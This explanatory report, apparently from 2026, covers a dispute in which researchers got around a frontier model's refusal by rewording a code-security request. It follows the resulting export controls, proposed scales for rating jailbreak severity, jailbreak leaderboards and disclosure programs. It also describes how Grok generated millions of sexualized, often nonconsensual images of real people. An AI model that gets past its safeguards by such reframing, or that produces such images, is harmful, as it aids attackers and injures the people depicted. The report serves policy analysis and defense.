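The two sides dispute whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Ninety minutes was too short to train a new classifier, but Anthropic could have paused access for a weekend while it investigated. It kept the model online until the order arrived.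 Uren, who criticizes both sides, thinks Anthropic should simply have agreed to reassess its guardrails.

Some of the administration's claims went well beyond the public evidence. Fox Business, relying largely on officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes anything like that.

The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards by design. Semafor reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would be a reason to restrict that model. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

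### The case for Anthropic

Moussouris argued that the researchers had asked for fixes for the flaws in a file and tests to confirm that the fixes work, which defenders need every day. "That is not a guardrail bypass", she wrote. Yet in a TechCrunch interview, which appears in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, she called the method "a guardrail bypass technique". She explained that models without Fable 5's guardrails often answer the direct question, so nobody has to rephrase it. She seems to think that the researchers did get around a refusal, but that Fable 5 should not have refused.

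Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories by Sunday, June 14, and soon nearly 150, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all review code in this way, so the order had taken the best tools from defenders but nothing comparable from attackers.

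Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also described the jailbreak's limits. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and have it find every security bug, and that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

A long attack is much harder to get past a classifier than a single question. The mtslive newsletter gives the example of a British test in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time on each step, and that one block ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 steps would be:

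0.9³² ≈ 3%

A patient attacker could retry a blocked step or move it to another account, so the real chance might be much higher. Even so, getting one answer out of Fable 5 is weak evidence that someone could use it to run a whole attack.

The open letter is less useful as evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read the report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The signatories also claimed that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which would mean that Fable 5's safeguards are holding back very little. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If so, a serious jailbreak would matter a great deal, and Anthropic's defense depends on this one having been minor.

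### The comparison tests

To find out how minor it was, Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. The results were one-sided:

| Task from the Amazon report | Other models that could do it |
|---|---|
| Find the same vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Write the same demonstration of an exploit | All eight that Anthropic names: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

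Haiku 4.5 is the most telling entry because it was Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model and had been on sale since October 2025. An attacker who wanted this demonstration could have had it eight months earlier at a fraction of the price, so Fable 5's answer gave almost no additional help.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while its best public model was offline and after it had filed to list its shares, so it had strong reasons to want this result. Moussouris supports part of it, having told TechCrunch that other models could find the bugs in the report. Anyone with the report and a GPT-5.5 account could also have checked the main claim, so inventing it would have been risky.

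The more important limitation is that the tests measured only the answers Amazon obtained, not what else its technique could have obtained. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted. If these were easy to find, both weak and strong models would find them, and the comparison could not show whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find.

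In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that would settle this. Participants would search real, unpatched software for a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They wouldn't know where the flaw was. Some would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5, and others would use the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, the jailbreak provides real uplift. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such a test.

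### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts said officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness", but only days later, on June 19, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported the president's view that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly".

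On June 26, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

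Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government trusted vetting more than classifiers, since it knew who the users would be.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

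### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

A high success rate per attempt is less protective than it looks if people can keep trying. Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets through and that attempts are independent. Someone who tries 69 times then has an even chance of succeeding at least once:

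1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

Repeated attempts are easier to notice, however, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence about different techniques found later.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment today can get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request. The classifier therefore does little to prevent the harm described in the report. It is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, which nobody has shown.

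The extra protection makes the model less useful to defenders, because the classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has promised to reduce these false positives but gives no figure for them. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block the technique, contrary to her first prediction, but the additional false positives bear out her second.

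Anthropic reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, including the set that Amazon got past. Anthropic does not say that CAISI repeated the comparison tests, confirmed the 99% figure or found the Amazon report harmless. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement.

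### Why the two sides talked past each other

Sacks and Anthropic could both be right on their main points, because they were answering different questions. Sacks was mostly talking about whether the safeguard worked. It did not, since Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. The comparison tests do not change that, because the safeguard failed whether or not another model would have given the same help.

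Anthropic mostly discussed the model's capabilities, and said the model had done nothing for Amazon that weaker models could not do. Officials also had a view on capability, but they were judging the whole underlying model, while Anthropic was judging a few answers.

The remaining question is which uses Anthropic meant to block. Moussouris thought it should never have blocked a request to review code, so in her view the refusal was the mistake and the later answer was correct. Anthropic defended the refusal as part of its safety margin and called the request a borderline case. This fits its published categories for finding the flaws, since they treat flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to fit in, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as a high-risk use that it intends to block, and its allowance for what other models can do seems to cover only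 finding flaws.

A safeguard did fail, and in one case it probably failed to stop something Anthropic meant to block. But no public evidence shows that the help it let through was harmful, and a safety failure requires harmful help, so this case falls short of one. That conclusion could change if someone ran the experiment on unpatched software and found uplift.

The uncertainty would have justified a short pause. Keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks is harder to justify, because the government had the report and could have tried the same prompts on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon. If it did and still saw a danger, it has not explained what the danger was.

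### A decision by private letter

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of making the model widely available. When members asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought this and still considered them too weak for a very dangerous model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

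Kessler also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. An ordinary license application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not require their approval. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

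Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of frontier models. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he said such decisions need a transparent process with clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned the administration's motive, since it had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The hostility is well documented, but it does not show that officials invented the security concern, which Amazon had brought to them.

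Some Republicans also had doubts. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue but warned against cutting off defenders (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*). Two other House Republicans and two Democrats asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

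Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration again on August 4. In their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they called the process opaque and ad hoc and warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight might switch to Chinese ones. They also asked how officials would distinguish between "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". Lutnick had given Anthropic no specifics when he imposed the controls. When he withdrew them, he cited Anthropic's commitments and, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

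## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

Software security has had a common way to answer questions like the senators' for nearly two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each software flaw from 0 to 10, so a company and a regulator can at least argue about the same number. Jailbreaks had no agreed scale in June 2026, so Anthropic could call Amazon's finding narrow and officials could call it a national security threat without either having to explain what a more or less serious finding would have looked like.

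Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks on June 30, the day the government withdrew the export controls. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and is drafting it with Amazon, which had itself reported a jailbreak, and with Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

### How the draft scale works

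The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
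| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

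The assessor works through them in this order:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop. The finding is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. The provisional level is a floor, so nobody may lower it.

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces something impressive to a professional hacker but takes a prompting expert a week to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If a model lists 100 suspected flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the five.

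Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level, and allows for others. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. It may have no quick fix. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through a website's input fields, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

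Adding the scores is questionable because expected harm depends on the number of people who try multiplied by what each gains. A tiny gain should therefore keep the result small however many people can get it, but the rule about zero ensures this only when the gain is exactly zero. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 that is broad, easy and public could get a higher total than one with a gain of 4 that is narrow, laborious and secret. The assessor can raise the second score to correct this, but can't lower the first because of the floor.

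The capability axis also scores a jailbreak higher for helping experts than for helping novices. Uplift trials in biology mostly recruit novices, because a model that lets many more people attempt an attack can be dangerous even if it teaches specialists nothing. This danger applies to ransomware too. Anthropic's other axes capture some of it, since an easy and public technique will reach more novices, but only if the capability gain is above zero.

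### The CNAS axes

Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS proposed four axes that partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | CJS | Hayum |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
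| Does it work in a long, multi-step task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion, in part |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that gets one answer out of a model may not keep working through a whole intrusion. Hayum distinguishes between single exchanges, longer conversations and extended work by an AI agent. The CJS scale would partly capture this difference under breadth since, as Anthropic notes, a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

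Hayum's "unlocks" axis also accounts for the baseline by ranking capabilities that people can already get elsewhere at the bottom. But he has no rule that ends the assessment there, so officials would still consider how far the jailbreak reached and how many people could copy it.

He gives no scores or arithmetic and focuses more on who should assess jailbreaks. He wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response that matches the severity, such as asking for a patch, limiting access to users with a verified identity, or cutting off public access. In June, the government went straight to cutting off public access.

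### What CVSS does and doesn't measure

CVSS has been useful as a common language, but Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, warns against copying the way people used it. For years, federal agencies and many companies decided which flaws to fix first by score alone. A score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that considers such circumstances.

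According to the newsletter, the same problem is likely to arise with jailbreaks. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems, but none of the four CJS axes directly records what the model is connected to.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how these rules treat a change of baseline. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, this flaw in the Java library Log4j let hackers run almost any code they wanted on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. The flaw's CVSS score is 10, the maximum.

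Anthropic scores three versions of a jailbreak that leads a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, so the capability gain is large and the scoring continues. Even if the technique worked only on Log4Shell and scored zero for breadth, the assessor could raise the level, because Anthropic lists critical, hard-to-find flaws as a reason to do so.

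In the third version, set today, the jailbreak provides no capability gain, so the scoring stops at CJS-0 even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because CVSS rates the flaw itself, and a hospital that never updated Log4j is as exposed as it was in 2021. CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to that danger, so the two scores can differ.

The example is easy to score because the two dates are far apart. A week after a flaw becomes public, a few experts may have a working exploit while most attackers do not. A jailbreak that writes one at that point helps novices a great deal but adds little for those experts, so assessors could reasonably disagree about the score.

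### An unofficial score for the Amazon finding

Anthropic does not appear to have published a CJS level for the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline, so any score is unofficial. The CJS rules are still easy to apply to the public facts.

In its announcement, Anthropic counted weaker AI models among the existing tools that set the baseline. Such models matched Fable 5's answers in Anthropic's comparison tests, so those answers provide no capability gain. The finding is therefore CJS-0, regardless of the other axes.

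If the baseline includes only scanners and other tools that don't use a language model, the finding probably counts as some gain, at least for a novice, so the scoring continues. The researchers had planted new flaws in some of the code, which a scanner that looks for known flaws could miss, and Fable 5 also wrote a demonstration. Breadth would be above zero if the technique worked on more than one of the flaws. Ease would be middling, since the request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps afterward. Discoverability could have been low on June 11, when the finding was confidential, but it would get the highest score today because the press has described the technique. The total would put the finding above CJS-0, and publicity alone would have raised the total since June.

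The rating therefore depends on whether the baseline includes other AI models. For this purpose it probably should, because an attacker could have used them. A rating of CJS-0 also depends on judging the technique by the answers Amazon got. Anthropic defines capability gain as how far the technique takes an attacker, and nobody has shown publicly what this technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on harder flaws. CJS-0 is the right level for Amazon's results, but applying it to the technique itself is a guess until someone shows that.

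### A harmless answer from a weak safeguard

A jailbreak can be worth worrying about even if it released nothing of value, because it shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, and the developer should find out how. Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days, and the zero rule leaves that out of the rating.

One reply is that the scale measures danger and leaves the quality of the safeguard to other tests. Anthropic's behavior supports this reading, because it trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique even though it thought weaker models could do the same things. A low rating therefore need not mean that nobody responds. This division works as long as officials and journalists understand it, but a label like "informational" makes it tempting to take no further action.

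Hayum's proposal to test variants is a better answer. If assessors tried several versions of a technique on harder tasks before scoring it, they would learn whether it happened to hit the safety margin or exposed a general weakness. Anthropic's rules partly allow for this, since assessors can raise the level when a jailbreak combines dangerously with other open findings, but Anthropic does not say whether they can still do so after a zero has ended the scoring.

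### Does a moving baseline hide growing risk?

Every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a jailbreak that would have been rated serious in January can be rated CJS-0 in June because a competitor has released a model that gives the same help freely. The rating falls even though the danger to the public has risen. A developer that delays fixing a jailbreak could see its severity rating drop during the delay.

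Anthropic could fairly reply that a jailbreak rating is meant to guide how urgently people respond to one incident, not to measure the total risk from AI. An emergency shutdown over something that weaker models can also do protects almost nobody, which is a good reason to keep a moving baseline for incidents. But that baseline doesn't reveal the total risk, so somebody has to track it separately.

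The problem is worse if the companies' safeguards differ in strength, because the baseline then depends on whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, measured these differences in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts on four companies' flagship models. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas, counting radiological and nuclear weapons as one area.

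| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Newer versions were not always safer. Of the experts' jailbreaks, 10 were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

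The two zeros offer limited reassurance. Finding none in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the team did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses. CNAS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing, although Timm and colleagues had found none for that model.

They built their tests around a minimum standard, which a developer meets if common, easily found jailbreaks cannot reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. A model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks defenses that other developers already use and have described publicly. Results still varied in November 2026. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, one attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's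 Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results show a problem with a moving baseline. If Grok gives an attacker the same help after $58 of searching, a jailbreak of another company's equally capable model adds very little. That accurately describes the attacker's options, but it is a perverse way to assign responsibility, because one company's weak safeguards make every other company's failures look less serious. The minimum standard avoids this by judging each company on whether it has done what others have shown to be possible, regardless of what attackers can get elsewhere.

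### Fixed thresholds

The usual alternative to a moving baseline is a fixed threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards regardless of what other models can do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that all its members have published frameworks of this kind that cover advanced cyber threats, though it says the thresholds can be difficult to set.

A fixed threshold catches gradual growth. In the earlier example, ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, starting from 2%. If a company had to add strong safeguards above 5%, the fourth release would reach 6% and trigger them.

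OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. The comparison with o3 was therefore evidence about where gpt-oss stood relative to that threshold, not an argument that its risk didn't matter because o3 was already on sale.

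The official who referred to "the bar set by Mythos" during the Fable 5 dispute seems to have had a fixed level in mind. That was a coherent position, but nobody had written the bar down, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which jailbreaks would cross it.

Fixed thresholds can also be too strict. A rule written in 2021 against models that can find the Log4Shell vulnerability would now apply to every model that knows about it, and would protect nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

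A fixed threshold is better for deciding how well a company must guard a model, while a moving baseline is better for deciding how fast to react to a particular jailbreak. Assessors could also publish two capability scores, one relative to today's tools and one relative to those of a fixed year, much as Anthropic used tools from 2023 as the baseline when it tested Claude Opus 4. For most jailbreaks, the first score would fall over time while the second stayed the same, and the difference between them would show how far the baseline had moved.

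### Developers grade their own models

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes developers grading jailbreak reports with rubrics that submitters often cannot see. A finding that gets the top rating at one company may get little attention at another. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also think developers have an incentive to play down what outsiders find, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood expert testing and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim.

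They support the CJS scale, since outsiders can at least check the result against a published rubric. The floor stops a developer from lowering the level after adding up the scores, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. This is easiest with capability gain, because a zero there ends the process.

Outsiders can check a jailbreak's severity score only if they have the details, and many who have them have agreed not to share them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which can cover a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it. It is also unclear whether researchers who sign may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

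Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argued that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

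Anthropic's new program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is an improvement. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company opened up in cybersecurity but not in biology because the government had pressured it over cybersecurity. Gleave's organization would benefit from a bigger role for outside testers, but the differences between the companies' programs are easy to check.

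### Who would settle a dispute?

Anthropic's draft has no arbiter for cases where a developer and a government score the same jailbreak differently. Such a disagreement arose in June. A shared rubric would have narrowed it, but the two sides would still have disagreed about the capability gain.

Hayum would have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks, because they can test a jailbreak on many models and handle secrets. But both work for an administration that may be in a dispute with the company, as it was with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how long fixes took. They have in mind CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released an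 early tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals, and to publish how often they overrule the expert.

Resilient Cyber proposes giving the scale to an established security organization, preferably OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Its author is a founding member of that project, so his preference is unsurprising. His argument is still good, because companies that own the scale they are rated on will always have trouble persuading anyone else to trust it.

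The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

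### From a company draft to an industry proposal

Anthropic still describes CJS as an early draft, and there appears to be no public revision or government decision to use it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in CJS, but it is not clear whether the new system is meant to replace it.

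If developers agreed on a single scale, they would avoid the confusion of each company using its own. The agreement would not bind the Commerce Department, which could still restrict a model by private letter regardless of how its jailbreaks score. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If that body rated jailbreaks, the developers would have chosen who settles their own disputes, and the officials who shut down Fable 5 seem very unlikely to accept its rulings.

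## Grok's image editing: an intended function treated as a failure

Jailbreak scales don't apply when a model gives harmful help to anyone who asks. That happened in December 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into his social network, X. (xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.) Users asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images, and it posted the results publicly. Most of the people in the images were women, some were children, and many had not consented.

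The Independent dates the editing feature on X to December 29. Users could type a request under any photo, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but would show people from photographs in revealing clothes. xAI based this limit on how much clothing a picture showed, although the harm depended mainly on whether the person had consented.

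AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that simple requests worked, so users did not have to get around any safeguard. This means the limit on images of adults was set in the wrong place. The limit on images of children may have failed, since X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and so presumably meant to block such images.

### How many images

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe two estimates, one by their newspaper and one by a nonprofit that studies online hate.

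| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, using two AI models and some checks by hand | A random sample of 20,000, using AI assistance |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
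| Estimate | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%) |

The totals differ mostly because the center counted more kinds of image over a longer period. Its estimate for children comes from 101 images in the sample:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen that range.

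Neither total measures how many images were made without consent. Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the original photos or the requests. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that adult content creators were asking Grok to edit their own pictures to attract attention, and that these images made up a sizable part of what was visible by the second week of January.

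A third count supports the scale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 a day. The *Times* estimate works out at 200,000 a day. (Indicator gives Oh's 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which would not fit either of the other estimates.)

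### What X changed in January

X first restricted the feature on January 8 or 9, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said nobody could use that account to make images of "real people in revealing clothing". It also blocked Grok from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

These steps had some effect. AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in about half of Grok's images on X at the end of December. By January 13–14 the share was below 10%.

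But the new limit still depended on clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most of the requests X had named but still produced close variants. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could generate far more explicit material in private. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that the website required no login and that its age check, where there was one, was a box to tick. On January 9, the center's analysts found two ways around X's safeguards in 15 minutes.

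X was slow to remove published images. Of the sexualized images of children in the 20,000-image sample, 29% were still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X took down a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open the image.

Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A model usually lacks this information about consent.

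### Four legal routes

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 12. Other authorities opened cases, and their legal grounds differ.

| Authority | Legal ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Duties to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it | Open since January 12, with no findings |
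| European Commission | Duties to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to X, and to report on them before doing so | Open since January 26, with no decision |
| California's attorney general | Illegal content, under state laws on public decency and deepfake pornography | Ordered xAI to stop on January 16 |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection: the product's design and misleading statements about its safeguards | Sued on November 23 |

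California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to the images themselves. CalMatters (2026) reports that the deepfake law he cited was two weeks old and that he gave xAI credit for blocking some images where they are illegal.

The European case is mainly about what X did before the images appeared. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the Digital Services Act as the provisions at issue. A company can break a duty to assess risk without intending harm and without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Regulators also don't have to decide whether Grok or the user "made" an image.

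Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it even if X argues that Grok is a separate service.

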